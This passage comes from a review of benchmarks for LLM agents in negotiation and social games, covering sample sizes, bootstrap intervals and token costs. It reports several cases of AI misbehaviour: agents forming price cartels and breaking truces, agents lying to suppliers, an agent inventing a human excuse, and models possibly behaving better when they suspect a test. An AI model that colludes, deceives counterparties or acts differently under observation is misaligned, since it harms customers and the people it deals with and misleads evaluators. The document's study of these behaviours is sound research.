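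This distinction matters for the Arena's best-known result. According to Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, citing an earlier Andon Labs post, reports that the model broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. A broken truce is a lie only if the agent already meant to break it when it agreed. An agent that changed its mind later was unreliable but not necessarily dishonest. The share of truces broken would be a better measure than the count, because an agent that makes more truces has more to break. Keeping a promise to fix prices would also hardly be a sign of good conduct, since customers benefit when a cartel collapses.

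A model's final balance does not show whether it lied. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 and lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 also lied to suppliers but earned only $9,235.

### When the agent may know that it is a simulation

Vending-Bench does not instruct models to lie, but the setting may seem to permit it. The simulated suppliers may be dishonest too. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, also formed a cartel. In Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the Cambridge ethicist Henry Shevlin comments that models now have a good grasp of their situation. If a model recognises the simulation, it may regard an invented quote as a harmless move in a game.

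In that case, the benchmark could overstate how much the model would lie to a real supplier. It could also understate it, because a model that suspects a test of its honesty may behave better than it would at work. The transcripts alone do not show which effect is larger unless the model's reasoning mentions the simulation, and even then the remark may not be what caused the behaviour.

Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times but kept lying to suppliers. This fits poorly with the idea that it saw the simulation as a harmless game, since it would then have had no reason to turn down a profitable cartel. Its developer may have trained it more thoroughly against collusion than against false quotes. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law. It later moved towards price-fixing anyway, so recognising a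 rule is not enough to predict that a model will follow it.

An experimenter could run the same negotiation with and without signs that it is a simulation and compare how often the model lies. If the rates were equal, the model's awareness of the simulation would matter less. If they differed, a developer would need to know how often the model mistakes a real deal for a simulated one.

### Trading employees' belongings

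A market with real goods removes some of this doubt. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes one it set up among 69 of its employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees they represented.

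Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee was equally likely to get Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees learned only after a survey that one of the all-Opus runs was the real one. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners then exchanged the goods.

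| Outcome | Opus 4.5 compared with Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price of the same item when selling | $2.68 higher |
| Price of the same item when buying | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Fairness of deals (1 to 7, with 4 as fair to both sides) | 4.05 against 4.06 |

The price differences are substantial relative to the median item price of $12. Opus sellers got a raw average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. Switching the buyer's model accounts for only $2.45 of that gap in the estimate for identical items. The rest may reflect differences in what was on sale. Anthropic also cautions that Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities, which could inflate the estimates.

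People did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

These results don't show that Opus was more or less honest than Haiku. In one case, Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and accepted $35, while Opus asked $60 and several bidders pushed the price to $65. The higher opening price and competition among buyers are enough to explain the difference. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices after Anthropic controlled for what the sellers had requested in their interviews.

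The project could have tested whether agents were honest about sellers' price limits, because the interviews recorded the lowest prices that sellers would accept and a researcher could compare these with what the agents told buyers. Anthropic's analysis covers deals, prices and satisfaction instead. The agents also had less reason to deceive than they might among strangers, because the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive.

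The agents still said untrue things. While arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent apologised for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. The excuse gave the agent's owner no obvious advantage. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a human chatting online, a role nobody appears to have assigned it.

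## How many games are needed and what they cost

Many of the results so far come from small samples. Abdelnabi and colleagues played each of their scorable games 20 times, and Chen ran the escape room only five times per model with a reliable teammate. Mahmud and colleagues used larger samples, with each MixTalk sender playing 450 episodes per setting. Whether these samples are large enough depends on the size of the difference the experimenter wants to detect.

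### Small differences need many games

Suppose one agent reaches a deal in 55% of its games and another in 50%. Before testing for a difference, an experimenter usually fixes two error rates. At a 5% significance level, the test gives a false alarm for 5% of equally good pairs. At 80% power, it detects a real difference of the expected size in 80% of attempts. Each agent then has to play about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

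games, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and 7.85 follows from the two error rates. For 0.55 and 0.50, the bracket is 0.4975 and the squared difference is 0.0025, which gives about 1,560 games per agent.

| Success rates to tell apart | Games per agent |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 |

Halving the difference to be detected between two agents' success rates roughly quadruples the number of games needed. Estimating a single agent's success rate takes fewer games. If the rate is near 50%, about 385 games give a margin of error of 5 points either way at 95% confidence. With 20 games, the number used in the scorable games benchmark, the margin is 22 points.

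These figures treat every game as a success or a failure, but a payoff on a scale carries more information. If an agent's share of the surplus varies between games with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 250 games per agent are enough to detect a 5-point difference. This helps *PieArena*, where each model had only 144 negotiations per case.

### Why rounds don't count as games

The rounds of one repeated game resemble each other, so 100 games of 20 rounds yield 2,000 decisions but less information than 2,000 independent decisions would. When an agent in a stag hunt switches permanently to hare, for example, its later rounds repeat one decision and add almost no information.

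If any two rounds of the same game have a correlation of ρ, then m rounds carry as much information about an average as

m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent rounds. With 20 rounds and a correlation of 0.3, this is 20 ÷ 6.7, or about 3. Longer games hardly help, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here. The 2,000 decisions are therefore worth about 300. An experimenter who treats them as independent would report a margin of 2.2 points around a rate of 50%, when the true margin is 5.7.

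Resampling whole games, a method called the bootstrap, avoids this mistake without requiring an estimate of ρ. From 100 games, a program draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the rounds of each game it draws. It calculates the average, then repeats this thousands of times. The range that contains the middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval.

When agents carry memories from one game to the next, a bootstrap has to resample whole runs of games rather than single games. Part of Chen's experiment had only five runs, which allow just 126 different samples, so even a correct bootstrap estimates the uncertainty poorly.

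*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide confidence intervals can be when they are calculated properly. Eurogames are strategy board games, such as *Splendor* and *Azul*, in which players compete for shared resources. The agents could not talk or negotiate, but the statistical problem is the same. Twelve combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and manages its memory, played 480 three-player matches. Each match produces three comparisons between players that depend on the same play, so Zhang and colleagues resampled whole matches, 5,000 times for each game.

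The two best entries used the same model, GPT-5.6-Sol, in two harnesses. On average they outranked 75.6% and 75.4% of their opponents. Each entry had played 120 matches, but the 95% interval for the 0.2-point difference still runs from −8.6 to 9.3 points. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of matches, so detecting a 0.2-point gap would take about 2,000 times as many. The interval also accounts only for luck within the ten games, not for uncertainty from the choice of games.

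To compare harnesses directly, the arena played matches in groups of four that shared a starting position and seat. It resampled each group as a unit because matches from the same starting position are related in the same way as rounds of one game.

### The price of one negotiation

Companies that offer language models charge by the token, a piece of text averaging a little less than a word, and set separate prices for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. A model keeps nothing between calls, so the program must resend the instructions and the whole conversation with every new message.

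Take a negotiation with 20 messages of 200 tokens, ten from each side. Each agent has 1,500 tokens of instructions and writes 1,000 tokens of private reasoning before each message, which the program doesn't send back to it later. For n messages, the two agents together

- read 1,500n + 200 × n(n − 1)/2 tokens
- write 1,200n tokens.

With 20 messages, they read 30,000 tokens of instructions and 38,000 of earlier conversation, or 68,000 in total, and write 24,000.

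*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports token counts and costs for 39 models in ten games. Claude Opus 5 cost about $6.80 per million tokens in poker, where it mostly reads, and $23.80 in a board game where it mostly writes. Prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written would fit both figures. At those prices, the negotiation would cost $0.94, with $0.34 for reading and $0.60 for writing.

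| Messages | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24,000 | 12,000 | $0.42 |
| 20 | 68,000 | 24,000 | $0.94 |
| 40 | 216,000 | 48,000 | $2.28 |
| 80 | 752,000 | 96,000 | $6.16 |

The cost of writing grows in proportion to the number of messages, but the cost of reading grows with its square. When a conversation is twice as long, the agents read it twice as often and read about twice as much text each time. In the short games, most of the spending goes to reasoning, while at 80 messages more than half goes to reading.

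Some companies charge less for text that a model has recently processed, a discount known as prompt caching. An experimenter can also show the agents only the latest messages, as Abdelnabi and colleagues did with a limit of six. In the 80-message game, that limit would cut the input from 752,000 tokens to 212,000. It would also remove evidence needed for selective trust, because an agent could no longer compare a claim in message 70 with what the same party said in message 10.

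A tournament multiplies the price of a game. Ten models form 45 pairings, and every pairing should play with the roles both ways round.

| Games per pairing in each role | Games per model | Games in all | Margin for one model's success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 108 | 540 | 9.4 points | $508 |
| 20 | 360 | 1,800 | 5.2 points | $1,692 |
| 87 | 1,566 | 7,830 | 2.5 points | $7,360 |

The number of games in the last row is enough to distinguish a success rate of 55% from one of 50%, averaged over all opponents. Getting the same precision for each of three stories or three sets of rules would cost three times as much. Even then, each pairing of a model with an opponent has only 174 games, so estimates of how that model treats that opponent have a margin of error of 7 percentage points.

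### A ranking for $1.44 million

Plomecka and colleagues ranked 39 models that play on Game Arena, a platform run by the data-science site Kaggle. By November 2026 the models had played 147,015 episodes, which cost about $1.44 million. If every pair of models had played the maximum number of episodes for each game, they would have played 384,200 episodes, which would have cost $3.81 million.

| Game | Episodes | Turns per side | Total cost | Cost per episode |
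|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 28,326 | 3.9 | $15,892 | $0.56 |
| Word association | 9,612 | 13.0 | $7,049 | $0.73 |
| Chess | 8,838 | 42.2 | $72,977 | $8.26 |
| Poker | 29,932 | 257.6 | $1,042,330 | $34.82 |
| All ten games | 147,015 | | $1,437,608 | $9.78 |

Poker accounted for 72.5% of the spending because each episode lasts 100 hands. A turn costs roughly 7 cents, about the same as in the bargaining game, where two players with private values divide books, hats and basketballs. A bargaining episode takes only about four turns a side, so bargaining accounted for almost a fifth of the episodes but 1.1% of the spending.

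The money saved comes from a program that decides which models should meet next. In each game, every pair of models starts with a target number of episodes for each seat order, which is 20 in most games, 40 in bargaining and 100 in poker. About every four minutes, the program takes the results so far and estimates a strength for every model in that game. For each pair, it then calculates

q = Φ(difference in strength ÷ standard error of the difference)

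where the difference is taken as positive and Φ converts the ratio into a probability on the normal curve. The result is roughly the program's confidence that the model with the higher estimate really is stronger.

While q is 0.95 or less, the target stays as it is. Above 0.95, the program keeps only a fraction of it:

fraction kept = 1 − [20(q − 0.95)]³

In bargaining, a q of 0.98 lowers the target from 40 episodes to 31, and a q of 0.99 lowers it to 19. A pair that has already played 25 episodes plays six more in the first case and none in the second. If later results reduce the confidence, the target rises again and the pair resumes play. Pairs of nearly equal strength used 95.6% of their maximum episodes, while very unequal pairs used 15.5%.

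Bargaining saved 50.5% of episodes, the smallest share of the ten games, partly because far more pairs of models have close ratings. The ratings span 317 points from the best model to the worst in bargaining, compared with 1,648 in chess. On this Elo scale, a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%. In bargaining, Claude Fable 5.2 in third place and Claude Opus 5.5 in eighth are 18 points apart, and their intervals overlap.

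Games against other opponents also help estimate the difference between two models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 met 22 times in bargaining. Sol won eight games, Opus won two and 12 were draws. Two equal players would split ten decided games at least that unevenly about 11% of the time. But both models had also played dozens of others, so the intervals around their bargaining ratings, 218 for Sol and 152 for Opus, don't overlap.

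### What the scheduler gives up

Plomecka and colleagues tested the method on records of an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 possible episodes. The scheduler chose among the recorded episodes and stopped after 1,462 on average, 76% fewer than the full tournament. It put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% when the same number of episodes was spread evenly over all pairs. For the six closest pairs, agreement was 75% with the scheduler and 61% with even spreading.

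The scheduler was no better than the even spread at measuring how far apart the models are. Its ratings differed from those of the full tournament by 36 points on average, compared with 34 for the even spread. This is expected, because the scheduler stops matching two models as soon as it is clear which is stronger. A buyer who wants to know whether an expensive model would get 2% or 10% more of the surplus needs the games that the scheduler skips.

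It also assumes that one number describes a model's strength in each game, which would not hold in a game with cycles like MixTalk's. If a generally weak negotiator had a trick that worked on one strong opponent, the scheduler might stop pairing the two before the trick showed up often enough to notice.

Because of a software fault, the scheduler treated correlated results as independent in the two team games. Each team consists of two copies of one model, and the scheduler counted every episode as four results, one for each pair of opposing players. This overstated the confidence of its rankings, so it stopped too early. In simulations of the word game, it ranked 1.68% of its "confident" pairs in the wrong order. Counting each episode once cut this to 0.26%, but also reduced the saving in episodes from 80% to 69%. Plomecka and colleagues, who report the fault, estimate that it affects the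 overall saving of 61.7% by at most about eight percentage points.

After all this spending, only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbours on the overall leaderboard have a clear order. More episodes would separate some of the others, but the design of the harness also introduces error. When Kaggle moved eight models to an updated harness and replayed their games, their ratings rose by 21 to 101 points, while those of unchanged entries moved by at most 27. The 95% intervals were about 14 points wide, but they account only for chance in the games and not for choices made in designing the harness.

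### SocialGym for $630

A university group can run a tournament for much less. In *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), ten models play 22 social games, from the prisoner's dilemma to hidden-role games such as Werewolves. The tournament had 4,588 episodes and 155,971 model calls.

| Part of the project | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Tournament | $170 |
| Tests of whether written strategy advice improves play | $300 |
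| Games between copies of one model | $50 |
| Games against a player that moves at random | $50 |
| Games with the discussion removed | $40 |
| Other benchmarks, for comparison | $20 |
| Writing the advice and labelling alliances | under $10 |
| Total | $630 |

The tournament's $170 covers only GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The other seven models have between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters and ran on the university's own computers, whose cost He and colleagues do not report. If the three paid models made about 30% of the calls, each call cost roughly 0.4 cents, compared with 7 cents for a turn of bargaining on Game Arena.

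A random fifth of the episodes produced nearly the same overall ranking as the full set (correlation 0.94). The models differ so much in size and strength that a few games are enough to rank most of them, but not to separate close ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemma3-27B, which have the same overall rating, 1019.

Results for individual types of game are also noisier than the overall figure suggests. When He and colleagues ranked the models on two random halves of the data, the reliability was 0.97 for all games together but 0.68 for the economic games alone. These games, one about dividing tokens and one about trading cards, are the closest to negotiation. A benchmark can therefore produce a stable overall ranking without reliably identifying which model bargains best.

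### What reasoning adds and costs

In the 20-message negotiation, private reasoning accounts for $0.50 of the $0.94 cost. An experimenter could leave it out and play twice as many games for the same money. To measure what would be lost, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025, *The Price of Thought*) ran three games in self-play with reasoning on and off, in English, German and Italian.

In one game, the players divide a set of objects that they value differently. In another, each player has a private grid of objects, and they have to agree on how to move the objects until the two grids match. In the last, they share a sinking balloon and decide which items to keep within a weight limit. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of episodes played by the rules with the quality of the outcome.

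| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.5 | 61.1 | +31.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.5 | 61.4 | +29.1 |
| Claude 4 | 86.6 | 62.6 | +24.0 |
| Qwen-3 80B | 75.0 | 19.0 | +56.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 15.2 | 10.8 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1 | 35.7 | −20.6 |

Reasoning multiplied GPT-5's cost by almost four, although the paper's abstract gives an increase of nearly 400%, which would mean almost five times the cost. The two models in the Llama row also differ in training, because the reasoning version learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. That training may have damaged its ability to follow the games' rules.

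The gains from reasoning depend on the task as well as the model. In the English version of the dividing game, the closest of the three games to ordinary bargaining, reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 32 to 88 but Claude 4's only from 90 to 94. Most of Claude's overall gain came from the balloon game, where a player has to add up weights and search through combinations. With 40 dividing games per language, chance could explain Claude's four-point gain but not GPT-5's 56-point gain.

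The experiment does not show that reasoning helps an agent gain an advantage over the other, because either both agents used reasoning or neither did. The scores also reward outcomes that are good for the pair. In the balloon game, for example, a deal that heavily favours one side scores badly.

The study also predates every model released in 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and all the Gemini 4 models on Game Arena. In Game Arena's newer bargaining results, the price of a turn is a poor guide to the quality of the bargaining, and there is no sign that more text means better deals. Grok 4.7 used about 66,000 tokens per turn, at 39 cents, and ranked 26th of 39, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about 2,200, at 1.25 cents, and ranked sixth. These are different models, so the comparison does not show how either would do with more or less reasoning.

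### Where an experimenter can save

Using cheaper models saves the most money. On Game Arena, a turn by the most expensive model costs more than 200 times as much as a turn by the cheapest, averaged across games. In bargaining, Claude Haiku 5.5 did about as well as Claude Opus 5 at a nineteenth of the price. But findings about cheap models, especially on trust and deception, may not hold for the models that companies would trust with a contract. In most of SocialGym's hidden-role games, the smallest models were not reliably better than chance at voting for their hidden opponents, so an experiment on how such models repair broken trust would mostly measure their confusion.

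A game of ten messages costs less than half as much as a game of 20. But shorter games give a partner less time to build up a record, or to break an agreement after keeping it for a while. A three-game run of Chen's escape room would not have shown Sonnet's reaction to the late failures.

Self-play cuts the number of pairings from 45 to ten, but it can produce very different results for a model. When GPT-5-mini played the werewolves, who hide among the villagers and try to avoid being voted out, it won 89% of games against other models and 37% against copies of itself. In self-play, a model that is good at playing the villagers makes it harder for its own werewolves to win.

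Matched seeds make comparisons between agents more precise at no extra cost. A seed is the number a program uses to generate the random parts of a game, such as the price limits or the cards. If two agents face the same seed, a lucky deal benefits both and does not skew the comparison. On Game Arena, accounting for matched seeds narrowed the uncertainty intervals in bargaining to 88% of their width, which is as good as playing 28% more games. The disadvantage is that the agents meet fewer different situations in the same number of episodes, so a result might depend on the ones they happened to get.

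Swapping roles removes a bias that playing more games would not, such as the advantage of one side in the *PieArena* contractor case. But it also splits the data, leaving half as many games for judging a model in each role. A model's performance can differ widely between roles. In SocialGym's game about sabotaged missions, GPT-5-mini had a rating of 1296 as a loyal player and 1076 as a spy.

Scripted counterparts save little money when each model must play a set number of games. A script's messages are free, which halves the price of an episode, but each game then provides data on one model instead of two. At 1,560 games per model, testing ten models would take 15,600 half-price episodes and cost about $7,330, almost exactly the price of the full tournament. The main advantage of scripts is that fewer games give the same precision, because every agent can face the same hidden limits and the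 same luck, as in *TERMS-Bench*. However, this precision applies only to performance against that script.

Adaptive scheduling works best for ranking models by who wins. It is less suited to measuring honesty, because it stops once the order is clear, even if there are too few games to estimate how often a model lies. Gemini 4 Carbon, first on the overall leaderboard, has 3,739 episodes, while GPT-5.4, in fifteenth place, has 10,636. Carbon's late arrival explains some of the gap. But adaptive scheduling gives a dominant model few games against most of its opponents, and a company choosing an agent may care most about how that model behaves.

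### Rare betrayals

Suppose an agent breaks its word in one game out of 100. An experimenter who plays 100 games has a 37% chance of never seeing it happen. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, 299 games are necessary, and for a betrayal that occurs once in 1,000 games, 2,995. The rule also works backwards: if an agent behaves well in all n games, its true rate of betrayal could still be as high as about

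3 ÷ n

at 95% confidence. GPT-5.5 told no lies in KnownLieBench when it had only an incentive to do so. The benchmark has 112 cases, so even if all of them counted as independent tests, the true rate could be up to 2.7%. A company that handles a million claims a year could not take much comfort from that.

Comparing two rare rates takes even more games. It takes about 2,300 games per model to tell a betrayal rate of 1% from one of 2%, and 23,500 to tell 0.1% from 0.2%. In both cases one model betrays twice as often as the other, although the difference in percentage points is small.

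The usual ways to save money help least when measuring betrayal. Games have to be long because an agent may cooperate until late in the game, when it has the most to gain from betrayal. At $6.16 per 80-message game, the 2,995 games would cost about $18,400 for a single model. A longer game may not provide more chances to observe betrayal, because the partner often stops trusting the agent after the first one. Cheaper models may betray at different rates, and an agent that would never deceive a script with fixed rules might deceive a partner it can persuade.

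An experimenter can instead start each game just before an agent has a chance to gain by betraying another player. Shi and colleagues did something similar by writing the players' promises themselves and measuring only the next move. Every game then provides a test, and betrayals that are rare over whole games may be common in these situations. This shows how an agent acts when it has that chance, but finding out how often it would reach that point by itself still requires running the long games.
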